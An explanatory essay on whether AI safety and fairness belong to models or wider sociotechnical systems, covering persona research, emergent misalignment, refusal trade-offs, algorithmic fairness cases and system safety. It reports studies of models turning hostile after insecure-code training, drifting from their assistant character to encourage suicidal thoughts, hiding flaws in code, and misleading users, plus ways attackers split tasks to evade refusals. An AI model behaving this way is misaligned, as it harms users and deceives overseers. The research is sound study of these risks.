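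Interpretability researchers look inside the network. As it processes a token, the network produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a direction in the space of those numbers often corresponds to a recognisable concept, or feature. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives the example of a network continuing the phrase "Michael Jordan plays". The network carries information about "Michael" forward to "Jordan", combines the two into a feature for the athlete, retrieves a connection with basketball and then predicts "basketball". Researchers can check such an account by steering, which means adding to or subtracting from a feature while the network runs and observing what changes.

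Apart from interpretability, all these tests need something more than a model. The network by itself only gives a probability for each possible next token. To get an answer from it, a tester must at least write a prompt and choose a rule for picking tokens. Take one model and three ways of using it for arithmetic. The first asks for the answer immediately, the second asks the model to work step by step, and the third adds a calculator. Suppose they score 55%, 85% and 99%. Developers normally try several arrangements and publish the best, so the score they report for a model m is roughly:

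φ(m) ≈ max φ(s)

Here s is a system built on m, φ(s) is its score, and the maximum is over all systems the test's rules allow. A mathematics test usually bans calculators, so the published figure in this example would be 85%. A rival model might get a lower score only because its developer spent less time on the prompt.

The maximum score is the right one to report for a dangerous capability, because attackers will also look for the arrangement that works best. Nobody can try every possible system, so the published score is a lower bound on what a patient attacker could achieve. But the maximum would be misleading for good behaviour. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests under one prompt and 60% under another, an attacker who controls the prompt will use the second.

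### Weights, character or conversation

A model can give a kind answer in one conversation and a cruel one in the next. If it describes a plan to deceive its users, researchers need to know what the plan belongs to. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, a writer using the name Janus proposed an answer in an essay called "Simulators", which argued that a language model resembles a simulator that can produce many characters, or simulacra. Beckmann and Butlin's examples are a knowledgeable physician, a Shakespearean villain and a paranoid conspiracy theorist. The characters can have goals, but the network that produces them need not share them, just as a novelist can write a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. A tester who gets the villain to talk has therefore shown only that the network can portray a villain.

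ChatGPT and its successors complicated this picture, because their developers deliberately train the model to play one character, a helpful assistant. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the aim as putting traits, values and manner into the weights, so that the same base personality underlies every conversation. It also notes that researchers had published little about the practice by mid-2026.

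Marks and colleagues at Anthropic developed the idea into the persona selection model. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a network learns to predict people and fictional characters. Post-training, which turns the network into a product, then refines one of these characters, "the Assistant". The theory also predicts that in further training, each example serves as evidence about what sort of character would give that answer, and the Assistant becomes more like that character.

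A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose the network implicitly gives a 1% probability to the Assistant being malicious. A malicious programmer hides a security flaw in half of all programs, and an honest one makes the same mistake in 1%. After one flawed example, the probability of malice is:

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

After a second example, the probability of malice is about 96%. Real training moves in much smaller steps over thousands of examples. But if the user asks for a flawed program, perhaps for a security class, an honest programmer would be as likely to supply it as a malicious one. The example is then not evidence of malice, and the probability stays at 1%.

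Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to express hostility to humans when answering questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When other researchers changed the training prompts to ask for insecure code, the effect largely disappeared, although the code was the same.

Evidence from inside the networks also supports an explanation in terms of character. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four openly available models before and after harmful training. The training had strengthened features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening single features by hand made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and weakening them made misaligned models behave almost normally again.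 Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination.

Some researchers think the language of character explains too much too easily. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that such accounts anthropomorphise the models and depend on particular training sets. It proposes instead measuring how similar the training examples look to the original network. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) favours the idea of a persona but criticises an earlier study for relying on correlations rather than changing the supposed cause and observing the effect. Vetter and colleagues' steering experiments do change the supposed cause, so they are better evidence that the features matter, but they don't settle whether "character" is the best name for what the features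 represent.

If the Assistant is a character, a model might stop playing it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default Assistant. This let the researchers track a model's position along an "Assistant Axis" during a conversation. Models stayed near the Assistant's end during coding and practical questions, but moved away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In a simulated conversation with a distressed user, one model drifted so far from the Assistant's end that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range reduced such responses without making the models less capable.

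Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its intended character. They tested three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, and the leading companies' products may be more stable. But single-question tests couldn't have found this fault in any model, since it appears only as a conversation develops.

There is also some evidence that preferences can spread beyond the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user about to toss a coin. On heads, the user would pose a harmless problem about dice, and on tails, they would ask for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's text, so it wasn't speaking as the Assistant. It gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Its base model typically gave each result about 50% across many versions of the experiment, so post-training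 had produced the preference.

Several theories are consistent with this result. Marks and colleagues describe a shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has aims of its own and only wears the Assistant as a mask. In the operating system view, the network is a neutral machine for running characters, and the Assistant's traits have spread into its other output. A third possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about the 2024 Olympics, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If training rewards the network for denying knowledge of those Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The product would then mislead its users even though neither character lied, and a test of Alice's honesty would not detect the problem.

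Philosophers have also asked which of these things, if any, could have a mind. Beckmann and Butlin reject the physical machine because different computers may handle successive messages in the same conversation. They think the model as it runs through a single conversation is a stronger candidate. Jonathan Birch had objected that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. They reply that the network keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens and uses them constantly. They cite Llama 3 70B, in which the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. A critic could answer that the network can recompute all those results from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin also defend two persona-based candidates, one confined to a single conversation and one that spans all conversations in which a model plays the same character.

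Whether a model can be safe by itself determines how far a test's findings extend. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes how an agent's goals and beliefs can sit outside the model too, in an external memory that remains when the operator replaces the model.

| Where a harmful goal might sit | How far it would spread | A test that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Every copy of the model | Many unrelated tasks, including some without the Assistant |
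| Character | Every conversation in which the model plays that character | Questions about values, and tracking of the character's features |
| One conversation | No further than the transcript | Long conversations with difficult users |
| External memory | Any model that reads the same notes | The same notes given to a different model |

By November 2026, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) had described the persona framing as central to alignment. This framing has kept attention on the model because developers can train a character before release.

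### A thousand identical emails

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attacked the assumption behind much of this work in an essay called *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningless until someone specifies where and how people will use the model. Their main concern was misuse, and their best example was phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into opening a harmful link. The email might say only that a project is due and that the details are on the attached page. An honest manager could send the same words. The harm comes from the page, which the model has no access to when it writes the email.

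Suppose 1,000 people send a model exactly the same request for such an email, and 10 of them are attackers. The text gives the model no way to tell them apart, so its best estimate for any one request is:

P(attack) = 10 / 1,000 = 1%

If the model refuses every request, it stops the 10 attackers and turns away 990 honest users. If it refuses half of them at random, it stops about five attackers and turns away 495 honest users. Better training can't improve this ratio, because the information that separates the two groups isn't in the request.

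Now suppose that a filter at the recipient's end examines the linked page. It catches 90% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 attacks and, on average, 9.9 of the 990 honest emails:

P(attack | flagged) = 9 / (9 + 9.9) ≈ 48%

The filter stops nearly all the attacks and interrupts about ten honest people instead of 990. It can be a much simpler program than the model because it has access to evidence that the model doesn't.

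Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company hosting a model can gather more evidence by reviewing an account's whole history, which may include hundreds of requests, instead of judging each request as it arrives. If this review were as accurate as the filter and its mistakes were independent of the filter's, about 99% of the emails flagged by both would be attacks. But requiring both flags would miss about two attacks in ten, and in practice the mistakes would probably overlap.

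Narayanan and Kapoor's other examples have the same structure. A model that refuses to write falsehoods can still summarise true news stories, which a propagandist then presents in a misleading way. They cite research finding that true but misleading posts had 50 times as much effect on vaccine hesitancy as false ones. A model can't detect whether an essay question is homework. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist might ask are ordinary biology questions. This last example also relied on a 2024 judgement that information was not the main obstacle, since an attacker would still need materials and laboratory skill. That judgement becomes weaker as models get better at guiding practical work, whereas the phishing example doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

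*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) agrees that context is missing and proposes a way to supply it. A provider would verify its users, for example by checking that they belong to a research institution, and give verified users access to riskier material. What users say about themselves is of little use, because attackers can lie.

Narayanan and Kapoor allowed some exceptions. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, so a model should always refuse to make them. They also included the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text. At first they listed sexual images of adults made without consent too, but a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the person consented. They corrected the essay and added that many developers reasonably refuse to generate any nudity, because that inconveniences honest users much less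 than refusing to write any emails would.

The correction concedes something important. A model that knows nothing about its user can still be right to refuse if the possible harm is great enough. Let p be the probability that a request comes from an attacker, H the harm the answer would then do, and B its benefit to an honest user. Refusing is better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If 1% of requests are malicious, refusal is worthwhile when the harm from a malicious request is more than 99 times the benefit of a legitimate one. A phishing email probably doesn't meet that condition, especially when a filter can stop it later. Detailed help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people might justify refusal even if only one request in a million were malicious. Refusals can therefore be worthwhile even though, without context, a model will also block legitimate requests. The calculation assumes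 that the attacker can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted assessments to count only the risk that a model adds to what already exists.

How much context a model has also depends on its harness. In 2024 the typical user asked a chatbot for one piece of text. An agent that registers a web address, builds a false login page and then writes the phishing email has the whole scheme in its context, and its developer can train it to stop. An attacker can then divide the work among several accounts so that each part looks innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies again in that case, though the attacker has to do more of the planning.

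They still saw a use for testing models. They wanted red teams to give early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do, so that others could prepare defences such as email filters. They thought outsiders should do this work, because a company that builds the best possible attack with its own product may find a danger it can't fix. They also thought the belief that a model could be safe by itself had survived because it was convenient. If it were true, a company could certify its product before release, and courts would know whom to blame when a guarantee failed.

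### What travels with the weights

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model, while others belong in the surrounding system or the setting where it is used. He thought choosing between them took skill and that blanket statements excluding either were unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest, because O'Keefe was writing about the unit of intervention and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about the unit of analysis. Someone can accept, as many safety engineers do, that only a whole system can be called safe and still find that the easiest fix is to change the model's weights.

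The case for testing models is stronger for harm that no user intends. The phishing argument works because an attacker hides information from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor said that their reasoning applied less strongly to accidents, bias and reward hacking, and that studying models made sense where people rely on flawed medical or legal advice. A model that has learned to deceive its users or to insert flaws into their software can cause harm without anyone hiding information from it. Because the tendency is in the weights, it is present wherever the model is used.

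Central testing has a clear advantage in finding rare faults. Suppose a model hides a serious flaw in one of every 10,000 programs it writes, and 5,000 companies each use it to write 1,000 programs. Together they will receive about 500 flawed programs. Each company will receive an average of 0.1, so about nine in ten will receive none, and the rest will probably take theirs for an ordinary mistake. A developer who examines 100,000 programs before release can expect to find ten, assuming the model writes programs the same way in the developer's tests as it does for customers.

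Researchers can measure whether a model's dispositions stay the same from one setting to another. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five models. Earlier studies had reported that models have stable preferences, but had mostly checked this by rewording the questions or changing the order of the answers. Trhlik and colleagues changed the task, so that a model might have to compare two countries in answer to a plain question, or while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video diary script.

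When the models compared 50 possible outcomes, they ranked the broad categories in much the same order from task to task. But the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of 2.47. A model that treated one life in one region as equal to two in another when writing a news article might treat it as equal to five in a school essay. In the comparisons of countries, 37% of the tests for a difference between two tasks found a significant one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models. Some of this variation may reflect competent writing, since a good video script sounds different from a good news report. But a customer who uses the model to write news reports will still get the values that come with that task.

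Researchers usually test a model by asking it plain questions. On these, each of the five models leaned more towards favouring richer countries than it did on average across the tasks. An audit that used only plain questions would therefore have overstated this bias for most of the other uses.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) generalise the objection in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They imagine two clinics that use identical weights to answer a question about a drug interaction, but only one has a harness that makes the model first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. Testing the weights alone could not distinguish the two products. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), which resembles Zhu and Cai's notation. M is again the model, but S is the scaffolding, roughly the harness, and C is the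 context, including the users and whoever supervises them.

The formula still contains M, and their own experiment suggests how much it matters. They put three leading models into four set-ups and had coders grade 180 conversations without knowing which set-up had produced each one. One set-up used a prompt instructing the model to help users check its answers. This prompt raised one model's score to the top of the scale but had no measurable effect on another's. A hospital that copied the prompt because of the first result, but used the second model, would have seen no measurable benefit.

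Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a hard case for both sides of the argument. Someone who runs one at home can leave out the developer's filters and account reviews, so any protection that comes with the download has to be in the weights. But that person can also train the model further, and refusals are among the easier things to train away. Narayanan and Kapoor recognised this difficulty in their correction about nudity, which said that a developer could try to enforce a ban in the model, "at least for closed models".

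## Why did AI ethics researchers move from the model to the sociotechnical system?

Years before Narayanan and Kapoor asked whether a language model could be safe by itself, other researchers argued about whether a model could be fair by itself. Their models were simpler, and most were classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as likely or unlikely to repay a loan. These researchers also began by looking for the answer inside the model, and they turned elsewhere partly because of their own mathematical results.

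### Fairness as a pattern of errors

Data-mining researchers began studying discrimination in the late 2000s, but the subject became much better known in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS. This commercial program estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and some American courts consult such estimates when deciding bail, sentences or parole. ProPublica found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups.

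Both had their figures right, but they were using different definitions of fairness. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains why a program usually can't satisfy both:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, and p is the share of the whole group that reoffends. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The table applies these rates to two groups of 1,000 people, with an invented PPV of 60% and FNR of 30% for both.

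| | p = 51% | p = 39% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 357 | 273 |
| Everyone rated high risk | 595 | 455 |
| People rated high risk who don't reoffend | 238 | 182 |
| False positive rate | 238 / 490 = 49% | 182 / 610 = 30% |

The first group gets more high-risk ratings, so it also gets more wrong ones, and these fall on fewer people who don't reoffend. The false positive rates can be equal only if the PPV or the false negative rate differs between the groups.

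Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They wanted a score of 30% to mean a 30% chance of reoffending in each group. They also wanted the average score to be the same in both groups among people who would reoffend, and among people who wouldn't. Scores can meet all these conditions only if the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect, and can nearly meet them only if one of those two cases is nearly true. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so a panel of human experts would face the same limits.

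After these results, an engineer couldn't simply make a program fair. Somebody had to decide which errors mattered most, and that depended on what happened to people after the program rated them. Chouldechova took a first step towards accounting for this by adding a sentencing policy to the calculation. If everyone rated high risk gets the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum, the gap between two groups' average penalties is the gap in their error rates multiplied by the difference between the penalties. With the false positive rates in the table and penalties of 12 months and zero, people in the first group who would never have reoffended serve just over two months longer on average than such people in the second group.

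### Where three fields drew the line

*AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compares fair machine learning with two other fields that study AI's effects on people. It describes each field as drawing a "bounding box" around the system it studies and connects each box to a particular fear.

| Field | Mainly inside the box | Fear | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
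| AI safety | A future agent and the people whose goals it should share | Extinction | Forecasting, value alignment |
| Fair machine learning | A classifier, its data and its results for different groups | Inequality | Fairness criteria, accountability |
| Human-in-the-loop autonomy | A robot or vehicle and the people around it | Accident | Control theory, proofs about which states a machine can reach |

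Human-in-the-loop autonomy is the least familiar of the three. Its researchers might design a self-driving car that predicts how the nearest driver will react to a lane change, and that switches to a cautious backup rule if that driver does something unexpected. Their unit of analysis includes the other driver, but only as a source of uncertainty.

Each field had already broadened what it studied. Robotics engineers had begun to study the person next to the machine. AI safety researchers asked whether an agent had the right objective, while most of their colleagues asked only how well it pursued that objective. Fairness researchers asked who suffered from a classifier's mistakes. But according to Andrus and colleagues, all three tended to go no further than their formal methods allowed. Engineers who model the effect of self-driving cars on traffic, for example, seldom ask whether such cars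 should become the main form of transport.

The link between each field's fears and its unit of analysis is an interpretation of the fields' histories. The influence could have run the other way, with researchers worrying most about the dangers they had the tools to describe. Fair machine learning also had the closest ties to social science. Its main conference, FAccT, had brought in lawyers and sociologists, who were well placed to identify what studying the classifier alone left out.

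### Three frames and five traps

The best-known case for studying the sociotechnical system is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes three frames. In the algorithmic frame, a researcher studying a program that advises judges on bail asks how accurately it predicts the outcomes recorded in its data. In the data frame, where most fairness research belonged, the researcher also questions the data and the outcomes, and compares results for different groups. The sociotechnical frame also includes the judge and the court, and the result that counts is whether the defendant goes home, pays bail or stays in jail.

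Selbst and colleagues call it a category error to describe a program as fair apart from its social setting. They list five mistakes, which they call "traps," that researchers make when they do this.

The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that has to be fair, and the main example is a judge who uses a risk score. Suppose the score wrongly rates 30% of harmless defendants as high risk in both group A and group B. In group A, the judge detains everyone rated high risk and one in ten of those rated low risk. In group B, the judge releases a third of those rated high risk and detains nobody rated low risk. The court then jails 37% of harmless defendants in group A and 20% in group B, even though the score's error rates are equal. A different judge could use the same discretion to narrow a gap that the score had created. In both cases, the designer's guarantee of fairness applies only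 to the score, not to who is jailed.

Judges do use this discretion. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, cites Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, where judges sometimes ignored the scores and differed in how they used them. Movva concludes that courts should stop using pretrial scores, partly because arrest records reflect what the police do as well as what defendants do. Supporters of the scores reply that a program only has to do better than judges, and a team that included Kleinberg estimated that using one could reduce the number of people jailed without raising crime. Such estimates are hard to check, since nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Movva also describes an experiment by Chelsea Barabas and colleagues, who built a program to assess judges instead of defendants, predicting which judges would set bail that defendants couldn't afford.

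The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions no longer hold. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied electrical equipment that French engineers had designed for West Africa. It failed there because they hadn't considered how villages would share a generator or how people would pay for power. A definition of fairness can fail in the same way. An employer who wrongly passes a weak candidate to the interview stage loses an hour, while a court that wrongly rates a defendant high risk may keep that person in jail.

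The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Under a guideline American regulators use for hiring, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. Many researchers adopted this ratio as a definition of discrimination, but in a legal case a low ratio is only the first step. The employer can then show that the test is relevant to the job, and the person complaining can point to an equally good test that excludes fewer people. Legality also depends on the employer's reasons, which the ratio doesn't measure. Firing someone is illegal if the reason is their race, but may be legal otherwise.

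The ripple effect trap is forgetting that people change their behaviour in response to a new tool. The COMPAS questionnaire asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. Once defendants realise that the answer may keep them in jail, they have a reason to lie, and a program that relies on honest answers becomes less accurate. A score that measures only danger could also lead judges to give less weight to rehabilitation, which is harder to measure.

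Finally, the solutionism trap is the assumption that the solution must involve technology. A court that wants fewer people in jail before trial could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence by default, and would need no risk score for them. Selbst and colleagues suggest going through the traps in reverse order, so that a designer asks whether to build anything before asking what to include.

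### Faces and hospital bills

Two studies from the same period help test the claim that fairness belongs only to the whole system. In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned faces, so the researchers assembled a new one from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and sorted the portraits by gender and skin type. The products misclassified 6% to 12% of the faces overall, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and as many as 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

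Researchers could find this fault by testing the model alone, and the companies reduced it by changing the model. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit, all three companies had released new versions that made far fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women. Amazon's product, which the first audit hadn't covered, misclassified 31% of them. A study of interaction could have shown whether the people operating such software notice its mistakes. Researchers would have had to study the wider system to ask who was using face analysis and whether they should be. More accurate software doesn't settle that question, and may make it more pressing if the user is a police force watching a protest.

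In the second study, the researchers had to look beyond the model from the start. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. They compared each patient's risk score with their actual health, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

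The software was good at predicting how much a patient's care would cost, which is what its designers had trained it to do. The hospital took cost as a sign of need. But Black patients face more barriers to getting care, so less money goes to treating them than to treating other patients who are equally ill. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) reports that 17.7% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, and that the figure would have been 46.5% without the bias.

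A tester who compared the software's predictions with patients' bills would have found little wrong, because patients with the same score went on to cost about the same whatever their race. Obermeyer and colleagues needed health records to find the bias, and had to know why the hospital wanted the score. They also examined how doctors used the score. Doctors could enrol patients who had missed the automatic cut-off, but their choices corrected only a small part of the gap. The most effective repair was again to the model. Working with the manufacturer, the researchers tried a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. It reduced the bias by 84%, but did not address the barriers that made Black patients' care cheaper.

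Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, find the same kind of fault in research on lending. American lenders long turned away qualified Black applicants by marking them as likely to default. A program trained on such records scores as highly accurate when it repeats the lenders' judgement and appears less accurate when it corrects it. Many researchers had concluded that fairness must reduce accuracy, but in a case like this, some of the apparent loss comes from measuring accuracy against biased records.

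Together, the two studies suggest that "category error" is too strong a term. Testing a model can show that a product works badly for some people, and the maker can often fix the problem in the model. But a hospital or court can still use the product unfairly even if the model passes the test.

### From a decision to an industry

Researchers can examine the decisions made in a court or hospital. Large language models had no comparable setting, so their critics looked at what it took to build them. In "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), Emily Bender, Gebru and two co-authors asked whether language models could be too big, starting with the energy needed to build them. They pointed out that the people likely to suffer first from climate change often speak languages that the models handled badly, so these people would bear the harm and get few of the benefits.

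Developers collected more text from the web than anyone could read or document, and young men from rich countries had written a disproportionate share of it. OpenAI had gathered much of the text for one early model by following links on Reddit, a discussion site whose American users were about two thirds male. Some developers filtered their data by deleting every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities, which also removed writing by gay and transgender people. The title of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" refers to the paper's view that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning, which the reader supplies. Very few companies could afford to train the largest models, so those companies had a great deal of influence over what everyone else studied.

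The paper recommended weighing such costs before building a model and collecting no more data than a team could document. The dispute over its publication also demonstrated corporate power. Google, which employed Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell, asked that the paper be withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru left in December 2020; she said she was fired, while Google said she resigned. Google fired Mitchell two months later.

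Some of the paper's evidence has not held up as well as the rest. It cited an estimate that designing and training a single model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Google researchers, who had a stake in the result but also had the data, later calculated about three tonnes. Language models have also become far more capable than the word "parrot" suggests. Neither point affects the argument about who selects the data, who can afford to train a model and who bears the harms.

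Over the next few years, researchers paid more attention to labour. Chen and Metcalf describe how OpenAI reduced the abusive text that its models produced. The company needed labelled examples to train a filter, so it hired an outsourcing firm in Kenya, whose poorly paid staff read descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. Tests of the model alone would have shown an improvement, but an analysis that included the workers would have shown that the company protected its users partly by moving the harm to other people. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson also argued in 2023 that only a sociotechnical approach could limit AI's present and future dangers.

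### How to study something so large

As researchers moved from studying models to studying sociotechnical systems, they needed other methods. Audits remained popular because outsiders can often do them without the company's help, as Buolamwini and Gebru did when they tested commercial products with photographs. But an audit of outputs can't show how people adapt their work to a machine, so researchers turned to fieldwork. Chen and Metcalf describe a study of Sepsis Watch, a program at Duke University Hospital that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its designers had thought carefully about how doctors make a diagnosis, but the researchers found that nurses and technicians did most of the work of responding to the program and interpreting its output. The program functioned because they adapted their routines, and measuring its accuracy would not have revealed this work.

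Other methods involve the people a system affects. In 2016, Congress required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and activities. The app was meant to make care more efficient and prevent fraud. But much of an aide's work doesn't divide into tasks an app can record, and aides found the app burdensome and felt under surveillance. Chen and Metcalf think asking the aides and their clients first might have revealed these problems, and might have led lawmakers to doubt that they needed an app.

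Impact assessments are meant to make such questions routine. In 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed that public agencies assess automated systems before acquiring them, publish the results and let outsiders challenge them. Some researchers now also borrow from engineering. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (De Souza Santos et al., 2026) adapts hazard analysis to look for sources of unfairness in staff decisions as well as in software.

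Studying the whole sociotechnical system can also reveal that two sensible measures conflict. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), who reviewed 310 articles for *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, give the example of laws that forbid organisations to record a person's ethnicity. Legislators intend such laws to prevent discrimination, but the usual technical methods for detecting and correcting discrimination need that information. A lawyer or an engineer working alone could easily miss this conflict.

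### The objection about scope

Not all fairness researchers have adopted the sociotechnical system as their unit of analysis. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared 45 reviews of fairness research in software engineering with 25 works from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness by how results are distributed, and 19 also treated it as a formal property of the software. The works from the human sciences put more weight on history, structural inequality and power. The search may have exaggerated this contrast, because its criteria for the human sciences favored works on social impacts and critiques of engineers' methods. But the engineers have a serious reason for their preference: they want a property they can define, test and verify.

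A court, a hospital or an industry is hard to test because it has too many parts to vary one at a time. A researcher who finds an unfair result may be unable to say which part caused it, and someone who blames "the system" may also have no one to instruct. Abstraction is meant to avoid this difficulty. As de Troya et al. (2025) note, it lets engineers split a complex problem into manageable parts by leaving out detail, although the missing detail may be what matters in a social problem.

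Selbst and colleagues accept much of this. They say that designing for every social circumstance is impossible and that including everything in the analysis would lose the benefits of abstraction. They propose including at least one technical and one social element and stating where the boundary lies. Applied to bail, this approach gives a testable claim. A researcher could treat the score and the judge as one system and compare release rates for each group before and after the court adopts the score. Chen and Metcalf add that "sociotechnical" shouldn't become a label for whatever seems too hard to do.

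A recent audit shows how far this answer works in practice. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, whose staff search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send shortlists to employers. The data covered five years and about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, the agency shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. Candidates aged 55 and over were missing entirely, although they make up 15.6% of the city's workforce.

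Galdón-Clavell presents these as disparities that a model-only audit would miss, but the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the wider audit. The narrow audit uses overall hiring figures, which already reflect the choices of staff and employers. Breaking down the same records by salary and working hours would have exposed two of the disparities without widening the audit. Nobody tested TalentClue's matching software by itself, because the company did not tell the agency or the auditors how the software worked.

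The audit also supports the objection. It couldn't separate the effects of the platform, the staff and the pool of candidates, and it had no data on qualifications or experience. Even the absence of older workers might be the result of someone trimming the dataset. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, but the audit couldn't identify the cause.

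The audit did find faults that the agency can correct without knowing the cause. TalentClue lets staff filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency doesn't record when they do so, which search terms they choose, why they reject a candidate, or whom the employer picks from the shortlist. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools but not of the process around them, so an employer there could comply with the law and still have none of these records. Barcelona's agency could keep them with little effort, and the next auditor could then begin to separate the software's effect from the staff's.

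## What did safety engineers add to the idea of a system?

The auditors in Barcelona found unequal results but couldn't tell whether they came from the platform, the staff or the candidates. Engineers who build aircraft, reactors and chemical plants face a similar difficulty after an accident. System safety, one tradition among these engineers, divides a large system by asking who or what controls each part and how that controller gets feedback on whether its commands worked. This gives a procedure with definitions and steps to researchers who study AI as part of a sociotechnical system.

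### Accidents without a broken part

With older methods, safety engineers look for things that break. In failure modes and effects analysis, used on American military projects from the 1940s, they start with a faulty part, such as a sticking valve, and work out what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start with the accident and work back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Both methods missed more hazards as machines came to depend on software, because software doesn't wear out and carries out wrong instructions exactly as written.

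In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different account of accidents. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The landing legs probably jolted as they unfolded, and the software treated the resulting signal as contact with the ground and shut down the engines about 40 metres up. The legs unfolded as intended and the software followed its specification, so neither had failed in the ordinary sense.

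Leveson's theory treats safety as an emergent property, which means it depends on how the parts of a system interact. A loss is harm to something that a stakeholder values, such as a life, money or privacy. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough. A control structure is a map of who controls what, from regulators and managers down to machines. Control actions, such as orders and limits, go down the structure, and feedback goes back up. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, even if nothing has broken.

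### The four steps of STPA

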